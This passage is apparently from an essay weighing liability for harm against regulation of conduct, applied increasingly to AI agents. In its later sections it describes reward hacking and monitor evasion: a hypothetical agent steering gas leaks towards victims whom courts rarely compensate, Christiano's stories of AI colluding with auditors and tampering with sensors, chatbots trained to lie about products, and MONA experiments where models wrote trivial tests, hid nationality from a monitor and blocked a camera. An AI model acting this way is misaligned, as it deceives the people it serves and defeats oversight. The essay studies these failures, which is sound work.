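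*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes two treatments that have the same survival rate but differ in the harm they do. The disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom then die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80 patients in 100 survive, so a hospital that recorded only survival could not tell the treatments apart. Yet treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies would have died without it. Treatment 2 kills 20 patients in 100, about 10 of whom would have recovered on their own.

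Their general formula is

*harm = E[max(0, U(default) − U(actual))]*

Here *U* is how well off the person is, *default* is what the agent would otherwise have done, and *E* is the average over the possible outcomes. Taking the larger of zero and the difference stops one patient's gain from cancelling another's loss. For treatment 2 compared with no treatment, the formula gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, counting survival as 1 and death as 0. A pathologist might identify the 20 patients whom the drug killed, but finding the 10 who would have lived without it takes a theory of how the disease would have progressed.

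Somebody also has to choose the default. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo for judging a drug and standard clinical practice for judging a negligent doctor. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a dispute whose outcome depends on this choice. A hospital reads brain scans with an AI system that is more accurate than doctors overall, but the system misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family compares this outcome with what would have happened if a doctor had read the scan. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes that could have occurred under that policy.

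A hypothetical example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that doctors would miss 10 tumours among 100 patients with operable tumours, and that the system misses 5, including 2 that the doctors would also miss. Suppose also that every patient with a missed tumour dies and the others live.

| Compared with | Patients the system harms | Patients the doctors harm |
|---|---|---|
| The doctors | 3 | 0 |
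| The system | 0 | 8 |
| A reader who never misses | 5 | 10 |

If a court used the doctors as its baseline, a strictly liable hospital would pay for three deaths when it used the system and none when it used doctors, so it would have a reason to choose the method with twice as many deaths. Beckers and colleagues trace this problem to the definition that Richens and colleagues use, under which the default action can never be harmful, however badly it turns out. The perfect reader is a better baseline here because the hospital's bill would rise with the number of deaths. But no such reader exists, and a court that chose it would be making a policy decision that no scan or autopsy could show to be correct.

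Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default level of well-being and accept that people will disagree about where to set it. On their account, withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States, where he can expect one, but not in a European country where he can't.

They also try to fix a well-known fault in the counterfactual account. Suppose a military drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to destroy. The refugees would have died anyway, so the simple account implausibly implies that the drone did not harm them. The proposed remedy is to ask what actually caused the deaths, holding fixed that the rebels never attacked. This gives the right answer, but it requires a causal model, which the parties can dispute. In another of their examples, a self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle. Its maker allows drivers ten seconds to take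 over, so the car doesn't alert its driver, Bob, and steers into a fence. Bob is injured, though less badly than he would have been in the collision. The maker recognises two options, the fence or the collision. Bob adds a third, in which the car alerts him and he swerves around the obstacle. To decide whether the car left him worse off than it had to, a court would have to judge how well he would have driven.

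### When AI systems optimise for the verdict

These difficulties existed long before AI. AI researchers add that a system trained against a human verdict will tend to find its weak points.

In item 18 of the list that MIRI publishes, Yudkowsky argues that a reward signal generated by humans is not a reliable ground truth, because an AI can earn a high reward by deceiving, corrupting or replacing the people who give it, as well as by acting well. In item 20, he argues that human raters make regular, predictable mistakes even when nobody tampers with them. The most accurate model of what they will reward therefore includes those mistakes, and a system that maximises their approval will seek out cases where they err. Yudkowsky was writing about raters and operators, but an award of damages is also a signal that humans generate.

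Lilley's case suggests how this might work in court. He smoked and had spent years repairing aircraft engines, and Weinstein thought benzene or radiation from the aircraft was a more likely cause of his cancer than dioxin. Suppose the agent at our plant learns from past verdicts that courts rarely compensate people whose illness has another plausible cause. It could then vent the gas when the wind blows towards a district where many people smoke or work with solvents. The judges would be applying their usual standards in good faith to honest testimony and unaltered records. But because the agent chooses where the courts' errors occur, those errors would not average out, and the plant would pay for fewer cancers while causing as many as before.

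Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes the same process across a whole society. Machine learning is good at pursuing whatever people can measure, so it widens the gap between reducing reported crime and preventing crime. At first, police forces that use it might lower both reported and actual crime. Eventually they suppress complaints, which hides their own failures and gives citizens a false sense of security. In Felstiner and colleagues' terms, the police have stopped people from claiming, so their cases never reach a jury.

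A later story by Christiano, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), comes closer to a liability regime. AI systems run factories, investments and armies in ways that people no longer understand, so people judge them by results. In one early failure, a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that does not exist. People respond sensibly by penalising any fraud that later comes to light and adding auditors and cameras. When drones become able to steal and kidnap without anyone knowing who owns them, regulators make attacks traceable so that someone is always answerable for the damage. The harm feeds back into the training of every AI system, and for a time people really are safer. But other AI systems build and run the cameras and the records, and their goal is for nobody ever to report a problem. In the end machines tamper with the sensors, and the reports show no problems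 while people die or lose all control.

Christiano sets this story in a world where alignment is harder and society more competent than he expects. He adds that some people, for example at MIRI, would find this particular failure very implausible. The story is not evidence that such a failure will happen, but it is a useful challenge to the case for penalising harm because the penalties in it work at first. They later fail because the AI systems produced every record of events that anyone has.

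### Scientists are human too

Frank remarks in a footnote that even in the exact sciences, facts are less hard than people suppose. He meant this to support his view of courts, but it undermines that view. Chemists misread instruments, choose convenient models and have careers to protect, yet they have established that ethylene oxide boils at about 11°C. If human involvement were enough to make a finding unreliable, nobody could know the boiling point either.

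Jurors seem to form opinions about harm rather than measure it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, most contemporary authors regard measurement as interacting with a concrete system in order to represent it in abstract terms. An air sampler at the plant's fence does this, but jurors never interact with the lymphoma, only with slides, records and experts. *Measurement in Science* warns, though, that the description also fits some kinds of perception, so it may not cleanly separate measurement from opinion. A more useful condition, from the encyclopedia's *Notes to Measurement in Science*, is that different instruments should give consistent results. Chemists can check one thermometer against another, but courts do not normally retry a case before a second jury to find out whether the first was right.

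Some legal findings face later checks. Nesson compares a collision at an intersection with Lilley's cancer, and supposes that the jury is 70% sure in both cases. Nobody produces new evidence about the collision, so that verdict becomes less likely to be proved wrong as time passes. But scientists keep studying dioxin, and may one day show that the jury was mistaken about its effects. A finding of general causation can therefore be corrected in much the same way as a measured boiling point.

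Courts may not welcome correction by later studies. Nesson suspects that any judge who expected a decisive study in two years would hesitate to let Lilley win before then. If Lilley lost and the study then favoured him, the court would not be embarrassed, since it had held only that he had not yet proved his case. The fear of being proved wrong therefore works against claimants. Defendants can also interfere with the science, which makes it a weaker check on verdicts. Nesson argues that when courts insist on statistical proof, companies have a reason to obstruct or skew the studies that would supply it. The study that most impressed Weinstein came from the US Air Force, which had done the spraying. It grouped pilots and navigators with the men who had poured the chemical from drums, which would make any effect harder to see.

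It makes more sense to ask how far the facts constrain a verdict than whether humans were involved in reaching it. One test is to imagine changing a fact and see whether the verdict would change too. If Kamuda had never had cancer, no jury would have awarded her $363 million. If her cancer had come from some other cause, the jury might have heard much the same evidence and reached the same verdict. In the brain scan dispute, the court can reach a different answer on the same facts by choosing another baseline.

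Judgments of conduct mix observation and judgment just as findings of harm do. An inspector can see whether a plant has fitted a filter, but deciding whether it was unreasonable to run the plant without one depends much less on observation. An inspector checking for the filter is closer to the facts than a jury deciding what caused a lymphoma, but a coroner counting the dead after an explosion is closer to them than an inspector deciding whether the company took safety seriously enough.

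## The case that verdicts need only be right on average

Kaplow (2015), in *Information and the Aim of Adjudication*, points out that a court that heard no cases would make no mistakes, and gives this as a reason not to rate courts by how seldom they err. For Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, what matters is how the law changes behaviour before anyone is hurt, when people can only guess what a court would later decide.

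A penalty for harm may work even if courts often get individual cases wrong, as Frank and Nesson argued they do. The owner of the sterilisation plant has to choose its valves long before any trial, without knowing which jury will sit or who will be downwind. The owner can estimate only the average cost of a leak, and so will make the same choice whether courts get every case right or award one victim too much and the next too little.

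### How far awards can be off

In the earlier table, valves costing $20,000 a year cut the chance of a $1,000,000 leak from 10% to 5%. Suppose juries award $200,000 for half of all leaks and $1,800,000 for the other half, so that no award is ever right. Without valves, the plant expects to pay 10% × (½ × $200,000 + ½ × $1,800,000), or $100,000 a year. With them, it expects to pay $50,000 in damages plus $20,000 for the valves. The totals would be the same if a court valued every leak perfectly, so the plant still buys the valves.

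Awards that are too high or too low on average can change what the plant does. If *A* is the average award, the valves save the plant 5% of *A* a year, so they are worth $20,000 a year only if *A* is above $400,000. The technician saves another 1% of *A* and is worth hiring only if *A* is above $4,000,000. The next table gives the plant's expected yearly cost of care and damages.

| Average award | No care | Valves | Valves and technician | What the plant buys |
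|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000,000 | $500,000 | $270,000 | $260,000 | Both |
| $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $70,000 | $100,000 | Valves |
| $700,000 | $70,000 | $55,000 | $88,000 | Valves |
| $400,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $76,000 | Valves or nothing |
| $300,000 | $30,000 | $35,000 | $72,000 | Nothing |

The plant still makes the right choice despite this much bias, partly because it has only three options. If it could choose among many grades of valve, each slightly better and slightly more expensive than the last, even a small shortfall in awards would lead it to buy a slightly worse one. Shavell states the general rule that incentives are too weak if damages average less than the harm and too strong if they average more.

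The decision to run the plant at all is also more sensitive. The plant that earned $40,000 a year and did $50,000 of expected harm should have closed, but if awards average $700,000, its owner expects to pay only $35,000 and keeps it open.

### Injurers who know more than the average

Kaplow and Shavell (1996) argue in *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages* that precise awards have no social value to the extent that injurers, when choosing their precautions, don't know how much harm they might do, because precision then cannot affect their behaviour. Kaplow gives the example of a middle-aged accident victim who has lost a limb. A court can quickly award the average sum for such an injury. Medical and occupational experts could work out what the limb was worth to this person in this job, but no careless driver could have foreseen the answer, so paying for their assessment would not make people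 drive more carefully.

Precision matters when the injurer can predict the harm before acting. Suppose the wind carries the plant's gas into town on half of the days when it has to release some, doing $90,000 of harm. On the other days the gas drifts over the river and does $10,000. A scrubber prevents the harm but costs $30,000 each time. If courts award the actual harm, an agent that can forecast the wind uses the scrubber only on town days, which is the best policy. If they always award the $50,000 average, it uses the scrubber on river days too, spending $30,000 to prevent $10,000 of harm. If the scrubber cost $60,000, an agent facing the average award would never use it, even on town days.

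Precise awards can also lead an injurer to find out more. Without a forecast, the agent would use the $30,000 scrubber every time. With a forecast, the agent's average cost would fall to $20,000, so it would pay up to $10,000 for one. If the court always awarded the average harm, the forecast would be worth nothing to the agent.

Rough awards are therefore harmless only to the extent that the injurer can't tell one situation from another, and a capable AI agent is likely to be better at this than a driver. An agent that can run a plant can probably forecast the wind easily. For such an agent, awards have to be right on average in each kind of situation it can distinguish, which is a much stricter condition than being right on average overall. The agent that vented gas towards smokers exploited the difference between these two conditions.

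### Mistakes about liability

Courts also make mistakes about whether the defendant should pay. Wrongly rejected claims lower the average payment. If a court valued every leak at exactly $1,000,000 but rejected six in ten valid claims, the plant would pay an average of $400,000 per leak, which is the threshold. Injuries that nobody reports have the same effect.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability*, consider why such errors are worth reducing. Punishing the innocent can weaken deterrence just as acquitting the guilty does, because people are deterred by how much more they expect to pay if they break the rule than if they don't. Suppose the plant would save $50,000 a year by venting gas illegally, and an inspector visits every year and fines it $100,000 if she decides that it did. She is right 70% of the time, whether it vented or not. The plant therefore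 expects to pay $70,000 in fines if it vents and $30,000 if it doesn't. Venting adds only $40,000 to its expected fines, so the plant vents, even though $70,000 is more than it saves. If the inspector cut her mistaken fines from 30% to 10%, venting would add $60,000 and the plant would stop.

Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) found in an experiment that the two kinds of error did not affect deterrence equally. Standard expected utility theory, which allows for a dislike of risk, could explain the difference, and loss aversion played no significant part. This modestly supports the economists' assumption that people respond to the penalties they expect.

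Some mistaken findings of harm do less damage. Suppose a solvent factory next door also makes people ill, and courts wrongly charge the sterilisation plant $30,000 a year for the factory's victims, whatever valves the plant has. The charge adds $30,000 to the annual cost of every option, so the valves save the plant as much as before. But the charge could still force a useful plant to close.

Sometimes a court doesn't need to know which victims the defendant harmed. Suppose that a hundred neighbours have cancer and the gas caused thirty of the cases, but nobody can tell which thirty. If every case involves the same loss, the plant pays the same total whether the court compensates those thirty in full or gives all hundred neighbours 30% of their losses. Kaplow argues that partial payment for everyone would also compensate people better, since the illness does the same harm whatever caused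 it. The disagreement between the two Willowbrook juries would then matter less, as long as juries overall blamed the gas for about the right share of cancers. But every case may rely on the same few studies of the gas, and if those studies understate the share by half, the error will affect every case in the same direction and won't average out.

Random errors about care cause a different problem. In one of Shavell's examples, an accident does harm of 100, and moderate care is best for society. The court's negligence rule requires moderate care, but the court often misjudges how careful the injurer was. It is wrong by one level in either direction 33% of the time, and by two levels 5% of the time, where the scale allows.

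| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Total cost to society | Injurer's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 9.3 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 13 | 6.3 |
| High | 5 | 9% | 14 | 5.45 |

The injurer chooses high care, which is more than is best for society. If someone takes moderate care, the court is as likely to err in their favour as against them, but an injurer wrongly held negligent must pay for the whole loss, while extra care costs only a little. Shavell suggests that a doctor who has listened carefully to a patient's heart may order a redundant electrocardiogram because a court can verify it more easily. Strict liability avoids this problem, so random error does more harm in judgments of conduct than in awards of damages. This is probably the best argument economists offer for penalising harm.

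### What has to be true for errors to cancel

The argument assumes that the court's errors don't depend on anything the injurer does apart from taking care. This assumption fails if a jury more readily blames a company it dislikes, or if the injurer chooses its victims, writes the emissions log or hires a more persuasive expert.

Claimants can also skew the average by choosing when to sue. Rasmusen (1995), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Error in Tort Awards*, separates errors that a claimant can foresee, such as those caused by a credible but mistaken witness, from errors that nobody can, such as those caused by a judge whose attention wanders. Suppose that each neighbour loses $50,000, that suing costs $40,000, and that courts award $30,000 or $70,000 with equal probability. If nobody can predict the award, everyone sues and the plant pays $50,000 per injury on average. If the neighbours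 can predict it, only those due $70,000 sue. The awards then look too generous, but the plant pays only $35,000 per injury on average because half the victims do not sue.

Rasmusen advises a court that faces predictable errors and doesn't know the typical harm to reduce every award. In this example, a court that cut the $70,000 awards to $50,000 would get every award right, but the plant would then pay $25,000 per injury, so the more accurate verdicts would make its incentives worse. Rasmusen also expects both kinds of error to attract meritless suits, which would raise the plant's costs again, though not necessarily in a way that rewards care.

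The injurer must also be risk-neutral, treating a 10% chance of paying $100,000 as equivalent to paying $10,000 for certain. Shavell notes that the gamble would deter a risk-averse injurer more than the certain payment would. Erratic juries could therefore make a family firm too cautious, even if their awards were right on average. A company whose shareholders also invest in many other companies should be closer to risk-neutral. An AI agent's attitude to risk would depend on its training, and there is no particular reason to expect neutrality.

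Finally, the injurer must be able to pay. Suppose the plant's owner has only $500,000. If every award is $1,000,000, the owner loses $500,000 whenever there is a leak. That is above the $400,000 threshold, so the owner buys the valves. If awards are instead $200,000 or $1,800,000, the owner pays $200,000 after half of the leaks and $500,000 after the rest, an average of $350,000, and doesn't buy the valves. The awards are still right on average, but bankruptcy reduces what the owner pays on the high ones without changing what he pays on the low ones. A legal cap on damages would have the same effect on a company of any size. The problem is worst for the largest AI harms, such as the million deaths that Weil worries about.

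### Paying to prove the truth

Kaplow and Shavell add that litigants usually gain from spending money to prove damages, and often spend more than is good for society. A neighbour whose losses are $50,000 above the average would spend almost that much to prove it. The plant would spend as much to show that another neighbour's losses are $50,000 below the average. Both claims may be true, but if the plant could not have foreseen either loss, proving them will not change its precautions next year, so the money spent on experts will not make anyone safer.

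Kaplow suggests that courts might commit to ignoring some truthful evidence. Shavell would have them use a simple formula for losses that are hard to measure, and allow no dispute about the result. Courts could still draw obvious distinctions, which cost little. Kaplow points out that hitting a pedestrian does far more harm on average than driving over some grass, and any driver knows this in advance.

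A fixed scale would also leave a defendant less to argue about, which is attractive if the defendant is an AI system that argues better than any lawyer. But the agent with the scrubber behaved badly because the penalty was the same for every release. To control such an agent, the scale would have to distinguish town days from river days, and account for any other differences the agent could see and use. Each added distinction would give the defendant more to dispute.

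The economists' argument weakens many of the objections to relying on verdicts. Witnesses who misremember and juries that disagree make individual verdicts unreliable, but a plant that cannot predict their mistakes cannot profit from them. The plant still installed the valves when verdicts were 80% too high in half of cases and 80% too low in the other half, but it would not have done so if they were always 65% too low. For a penalty on harm, the important questions are whether findings are biased in one direction and whether the party that pays can bias them.

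## The case for judging conduct

People who prefer to judge conduct point out that harms are rare even though dangerous acts are common. An inspector can see in an afternoon whether the sterilisation plant has the better valves, which halve the yearly chance of a leak from 10% to 5% in the earlier table. Over ten years, the chance of no leak at all is 60% with the valves and still 35% without them. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a plant has the valves, and about one in three careless owners would pay nothing over the decade.

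An AI agent may take thousands of actions in a day, nearly all of them harmless. Its developers can grade any of those actions and retrain the agent on the grades. If they relied on injuries instead, they could retrain it only after someone was hurt, and they would have very few examples to train it on.

### Who knows the danger and who can pay

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether officials or private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. He concludes that liability should mainly control ordinary accidents, but that the state should also directly constrain serious hazards to health or the environment, a category that includes the gas plant.

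Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, illustrates the point about knowledge with a live wire and an insecticide. If officials don't know how likely anyone is to step on an exposed wire, they do better to wait and penalise any harm. If they know that an insecticide causes cancer and its users don't, the threat of damages won't deter those users, so officials should ban the insecticide or warn people about it.

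He also shows why a penalty for an act can deter people who could not pay for the harm. Suppose an act has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000, and the injurer gains 50 from it. The expected harm is 100, which exceeds the gain, so the act is undesirable. A penalty for the harm will deter the injurer only if he has at least 500 to lose, because a 10% chance of losing 500 is an expected loss of 50. A penalty that is sure to be imposed for the act needs to take only 50.

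The gap between the penalty needed for causing harm and the penalty needed for risky conduct widens as the harm becomes rarer. Suppose a developer would gain $1 billion by deploying a system with Weil's 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. Deterring the developer would require a $500 billion penalty if it applied only after a catastrophe, but a $1 billion penalty if it were certain to follow deployment.

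This advantage depends on how often officials catch the act. If they catch one act in five, Shavell's injurer must have at least 250 to lose for the penalty to deter him. If they catch fewer than one in ten, he must have more to lose than if they penalised the harm, provided that the harm always leads to payment. Officials must also know which acts are dangerous, which for AI is harder than catching them.

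*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using both is generally best, because regulators lack information and injurers may escape lawsuits or be unable to pay. For example, the plant that paid for only one harm in four refused its $1 million filter, so a regulator should require it. Suppose a second $1 million filter would remove the 1% chance of a $50 million harm that remains with the first. It would prevent only $500,000 of expected harm at this plant, so the regulator is right not to require it. But another plant stores far more gas and could do $500 million of harm, which only its owner knows. Even if that owner pays for only one harm in four, the remaining 1% chance of harm has an expected cost to the owner of $1.25 million, so the owner buys the second filter without being required to.

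### The argument over regulating AI

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung made a similar case about AI in Lawfare in 2024. By Weil's account, they want to rely mainly on regulation, with liability filling the gaps until regulation is in place. They doubt that liability can deal with very large harms. They also worry that courts will change the law too slowly, that irrational developers will act recklessly despite the threat of liability, and that strict liability may hinder innovation.

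Weil accepts that existing law does too little to deter very large harms, so he proposes punitive damages for near misses. He wants legislatures to settle the rules early, because developers respond to the liability they expect, long before any court awards damages. He relies on compulsory insurance to deal with irrational developers, and admits that it is a bit of a hybrid between liability and regulation. In reply to concerns about innovation, he argues that strict liability discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. He adds that officials writing rules for a technology they understand poorly would make some too strict and others too lax, and so would give up more innovation for the same safety.

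The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped American nuclear operators' liability, required them to insure up to the cap, and left the public to bear the rest. Van der Merwe and colleagues see this as a possible model for AI. Weil replies that engineers know how to make a reactor safe, so regulators can order them to do it, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. This is his best argument against judging conduct, because an inspector can confirm that a developer ran every test in its safety plan without knowing whether the plan is any good.

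But Weil concedes that the cheapest ways to prevent small harms may do little to prevent catastrophes. A developer might train an agent never to trick trial volunteers, for example, without making it any safer when more is at stake. He also concedes that companies may be unable to keep out hackers working for a foreign state, however much they would owe for a breach, and that some harms are too remote from their origin for a court to assign liability. He imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and a rushed OpenAI system hurts someone. No court would plausibly make Meta pay, so he thinks open release may need direct regulation. Weil's title makes liability the centrepiece, but these exceptions cover much of what people fear most from AI, so his own argument leaves regulators with more to do than the title suggests.

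### The same act, with and without harm

Keating (2006), in *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck*, retells a story by the philosopher Jeremy Waldron about two equally careless drivers, Fate and Fortune, who each glance at a shop window while driving. Fortune drives on, but Fate hits a motorcyclist, who will need a wheelchair for life and sues for $5 million, enough to bankrupt Fate. Keating also cites a 1970 government study in which a "good" driver in Washington made at least nine errors in five minutes. Penalties for harm therefore reach a tiny and nearly random sample of careless acts.

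The economists discussed in the last section would not object, because Fate and Fortune faced the same expected penalty before they looked away. But this assumes that drivers know the odds, and Fortune may well conclude from the trip that glancing at shop windows is safe. An AI system that learns only from penalties it actually receives would likewise learn from almost every careless act that carelessness is safe.

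Keating thinks that strict liability can reduce the role of luck if the law charges accidents to the whole activity rather than to the individual who happened to cause one. A delivery company with ten thousand drivers pays for roughly as many accidents as their driving habits would be expected to cause. The developer of a widely used model is in the same position. If copies of the model take a careless shortcut a million times a day, and one shortcut in 100,000 injures someone, the developer will face about ten claims a day and can learn from them. This averaging doesn't help with a catastrophe that can happen only once.

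### How knowing the outcome changes the judgment

Courts usually judge conduct after someone has been hurt, and psychologists have found that knowing the outcome changes the judgment, an effect called outcome bias. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and gambles to people and asked how good the thinking behind them was. The answers depended on how the decision had turned out, although the participants understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. Hindsight bias is the related tendency to think, once something has happened, that it was always likely.

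Experts show outcome bias too. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 real cases that had gone wrong. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Reviewers were about 30% more likely to call the care substandard when the injury was permanent. The researchers had a practical reason to test for this bias because, according to APSF's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, a large American study of anaesthesia claims relied on such reviewers to decide how often poor care was to blame.

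Because the paired cases differed only in outcome, something other than the care must have changed the ratings. Reviewers could agree perfectly about fault and all still have this bias.

Later studies of doctors had similar results. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners in the Netherlands scored diagnostic decisions from 1 to 10, where 5 or below meant insufficient. The same decisions averaged 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* reports on 191 doctors, mostly emergency physicians, who rated care lower after a bad outcome in three of four cases. The exception was a headache case designed to show excellent care. Outcomes may affect ratings less when conduct is plainly good, but one case is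 weak evidence.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether the same thing happens with negligence. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording with slides about a drawbridge in Duluth. Some heard a planning hearing on whether the city should pay an operator to watch the bridge through the winter. The others heard a trial held after the city had hired nobody, ice and a loose barge had jammed under the bridge, and the flood had damaged a bakery. Actors gave the same evidence in both versions, and everyone applied a threshold derived from the Hand formula. According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), 24% of the students in the hearing group wanted the city to hire the operator, while 56.9% of those in the trial group thought it should have.

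The students decided alone, whereas real jurors deliberate, so the gap in court could be larger or smaller. The experiment also can't show which group was right, because the river was fictional. But if the students at the hearing were right, most of those at the trial would have punished a city that had been careful enough. With that much hindsight bias, a negligence rule comes close to strict liability, though the court still has to hear evidence about care.

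The law review article *Hindsight Evidence* points out that an outcome can sometimes be fair evidence of conduct. Suppose that half of all gas plants have the better valves, and that leaks are twice as common at plants without them. A leak then raises the chance that a plant lacks the valves from 50% to 67%, and a court that knew nothing else would be right to become more suspicious. This excuses the anaesthetists only to the extent that the files left something out. It excuses the students a little more, since a flood in the bridge's first winter suggests that floods are more likely than the experts thought. But the legal test is what the city should have known beforehand.

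### Whether judging earlier solves the problem

Kamin and Rachlinski gave some of the students at the trial a warning from the judge about hindsight and told them to imagine other ways the winter could have gone. This made no significant difference. Earlier researchers had urged people to try harder or paid them for unbiased answers, with no more success. Some scholars have suggested splitting the trial so that the jury decides on negligence before it learns the outcome. But jurors would guess from the fact that there was a trial that something had gone wrong.

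Hindsight cannot bias an inspector who visits before any leak, or a human rater who grades an AI agent's plan before the agent carries it out, because neither has an outcome to know about yet. The evidence of hindsight bias in anaesthetists and students therefore counts against negligence trials but not against inspections.

An inspector who underestimates a danger may approve it for years before anything corrects the mistake. Inspectors also have to predict what the conduct will lead to, and the party they are judging can influence that prediction. AI researchers have tested both sides of this problem, though they were studying training methods rather than law.

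### Chatbots rated after the purchase

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this rewards a model for making people optimistic. A shopper who has just heard that a television has every feature she wants will give the chatbot a high rating, even if the television turns out to lack one. They therefore had the rater see a simulated outcome before rating the conversation.

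Their main test was a simulated shop. The chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. Each customer had a requirement, such as 8K resolution. The researchers scored the result as 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the purchase failed the requirement, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. If the cheapest 8K television cost $1,500 and the customer paid $1,800 for a different 8K television, the score was 0.83. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and gave the ratings.

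When Llama-2-7b, a small model, was trained on immediate ratings, average satisfaction ended at 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but customers' average score was −0.71. The model had learned to claim that products met requirements when they didn't. When it was trained on ratings given after the simulated outcome, satisfaction was only 0.41, but the score rose to 0.18. The researchers found the same pattern when the chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses.

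They then tried two versions of another model, Llama-3-8b, on 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning it (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Customer's score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People could not tell the two chatbots apart before the outcome. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to judge conduct in advance, because the people misled had every reason to judge well. They had only ten shopping scenarios and chose from scripted questions, so the figures are weak evidence of how often real chatbots mislead people.

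The simulated outcomes did not need to be accurate. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own, weaker model, the score fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. They explain that the simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by slanting its answers. Kaplow and Shavell's argument about courts relies on the same condition.

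They also work out how much later one has to look. If the rater sees *N* further steps, the error in comparing two ways of behaving is at most

*γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)*

Here *r_max* and *r_min* are the best and worst possible results of a single step, and *γ*, which is below 1, is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With *γ* at 0.9 and results between 0 and 1, looking ten steps ahead leaves a possible error of 3.1, and looking fifty steps ahead leaves less than 0.05. A rater can see a television's resolution on the day it arrives, but the gas plant's cancers may take decades to appear, and a rater who looked only a year ahead would miss them.

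### Agents rewarded for approved steps

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) recommends nearly the opposite. The paper, from Google DeepMind, is about reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. It focuses on multi-step hacks, where an early step sets up a later reward and a human may not see the connection.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action that maximises the reward now plus all later rewards:

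*r_1 + γr_2 + γ²r_3 + …*

MONA trains an agent to maximise only *r + a*, where *r* is the immediate reward for a step and *a* is the overseer's approval, her estimate of how useful that step will be. The overseer can look as far ahead as she likes, but must not base her approval on what happened afterwards.

In one of the three experiments, a version of Google's Gemini wrote tests for a computer program and then the program itself, and earned its final reward if the program passed those tests. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then a poor program that passed them. MONA used the same rewards, except that the reward for the program did not affect how the model learned to write tests. Trained this way, the model scored lower on its own tests but higher on better tests that the researchers had kept back.

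In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, and then accept or reject it from the rewritten version alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model stopped mentioning nationality and conveyed it through tone instead, which the monitor didn't flag. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances doubtfully, then approved or rejected the applications accordingly. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality label didn't affect its decisions.

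This result is a warning for inspectors as well as courts, because the monitor was judging conduct and the model still passed every check. MONA worked because the rewriting step was no longer rewarded based on the final decision, so training no longer encouraged the model to hide the nationality.

The last experiment was a game on a grid. An agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. An agent that blocks the camera with one box can push both in and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the figures that DeepMind had released for one version of the game. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and played as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the agent never cheated and played as intended 99.9% of the time.

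Farquhar and colleagues then made approval depend on outcomes. In the loan task, a separate, frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the overseer approved the rewritten application if that decision proved correct. The model soon learned to hide the nationality again, because doing so led to better results. Asking for a forecast of the outcome could fail in the same way. Suppose, as Farquhar and colleagues do, that the overseer consults a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the cheating without understanding it. An inspector would make the same mistake by asking whether the plant was likely to lose a lawsuit rather than whether it was likely to hurt anyone.

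MONA does not prevent hacks that take only one step, and the agent still has an incentive to mislead whoever gives approval. It also rules out good strategies that the overseer can't understand. Google's program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go with a move that experts at first took for a blunder, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues present MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and do not recommend it for those of early 2025.

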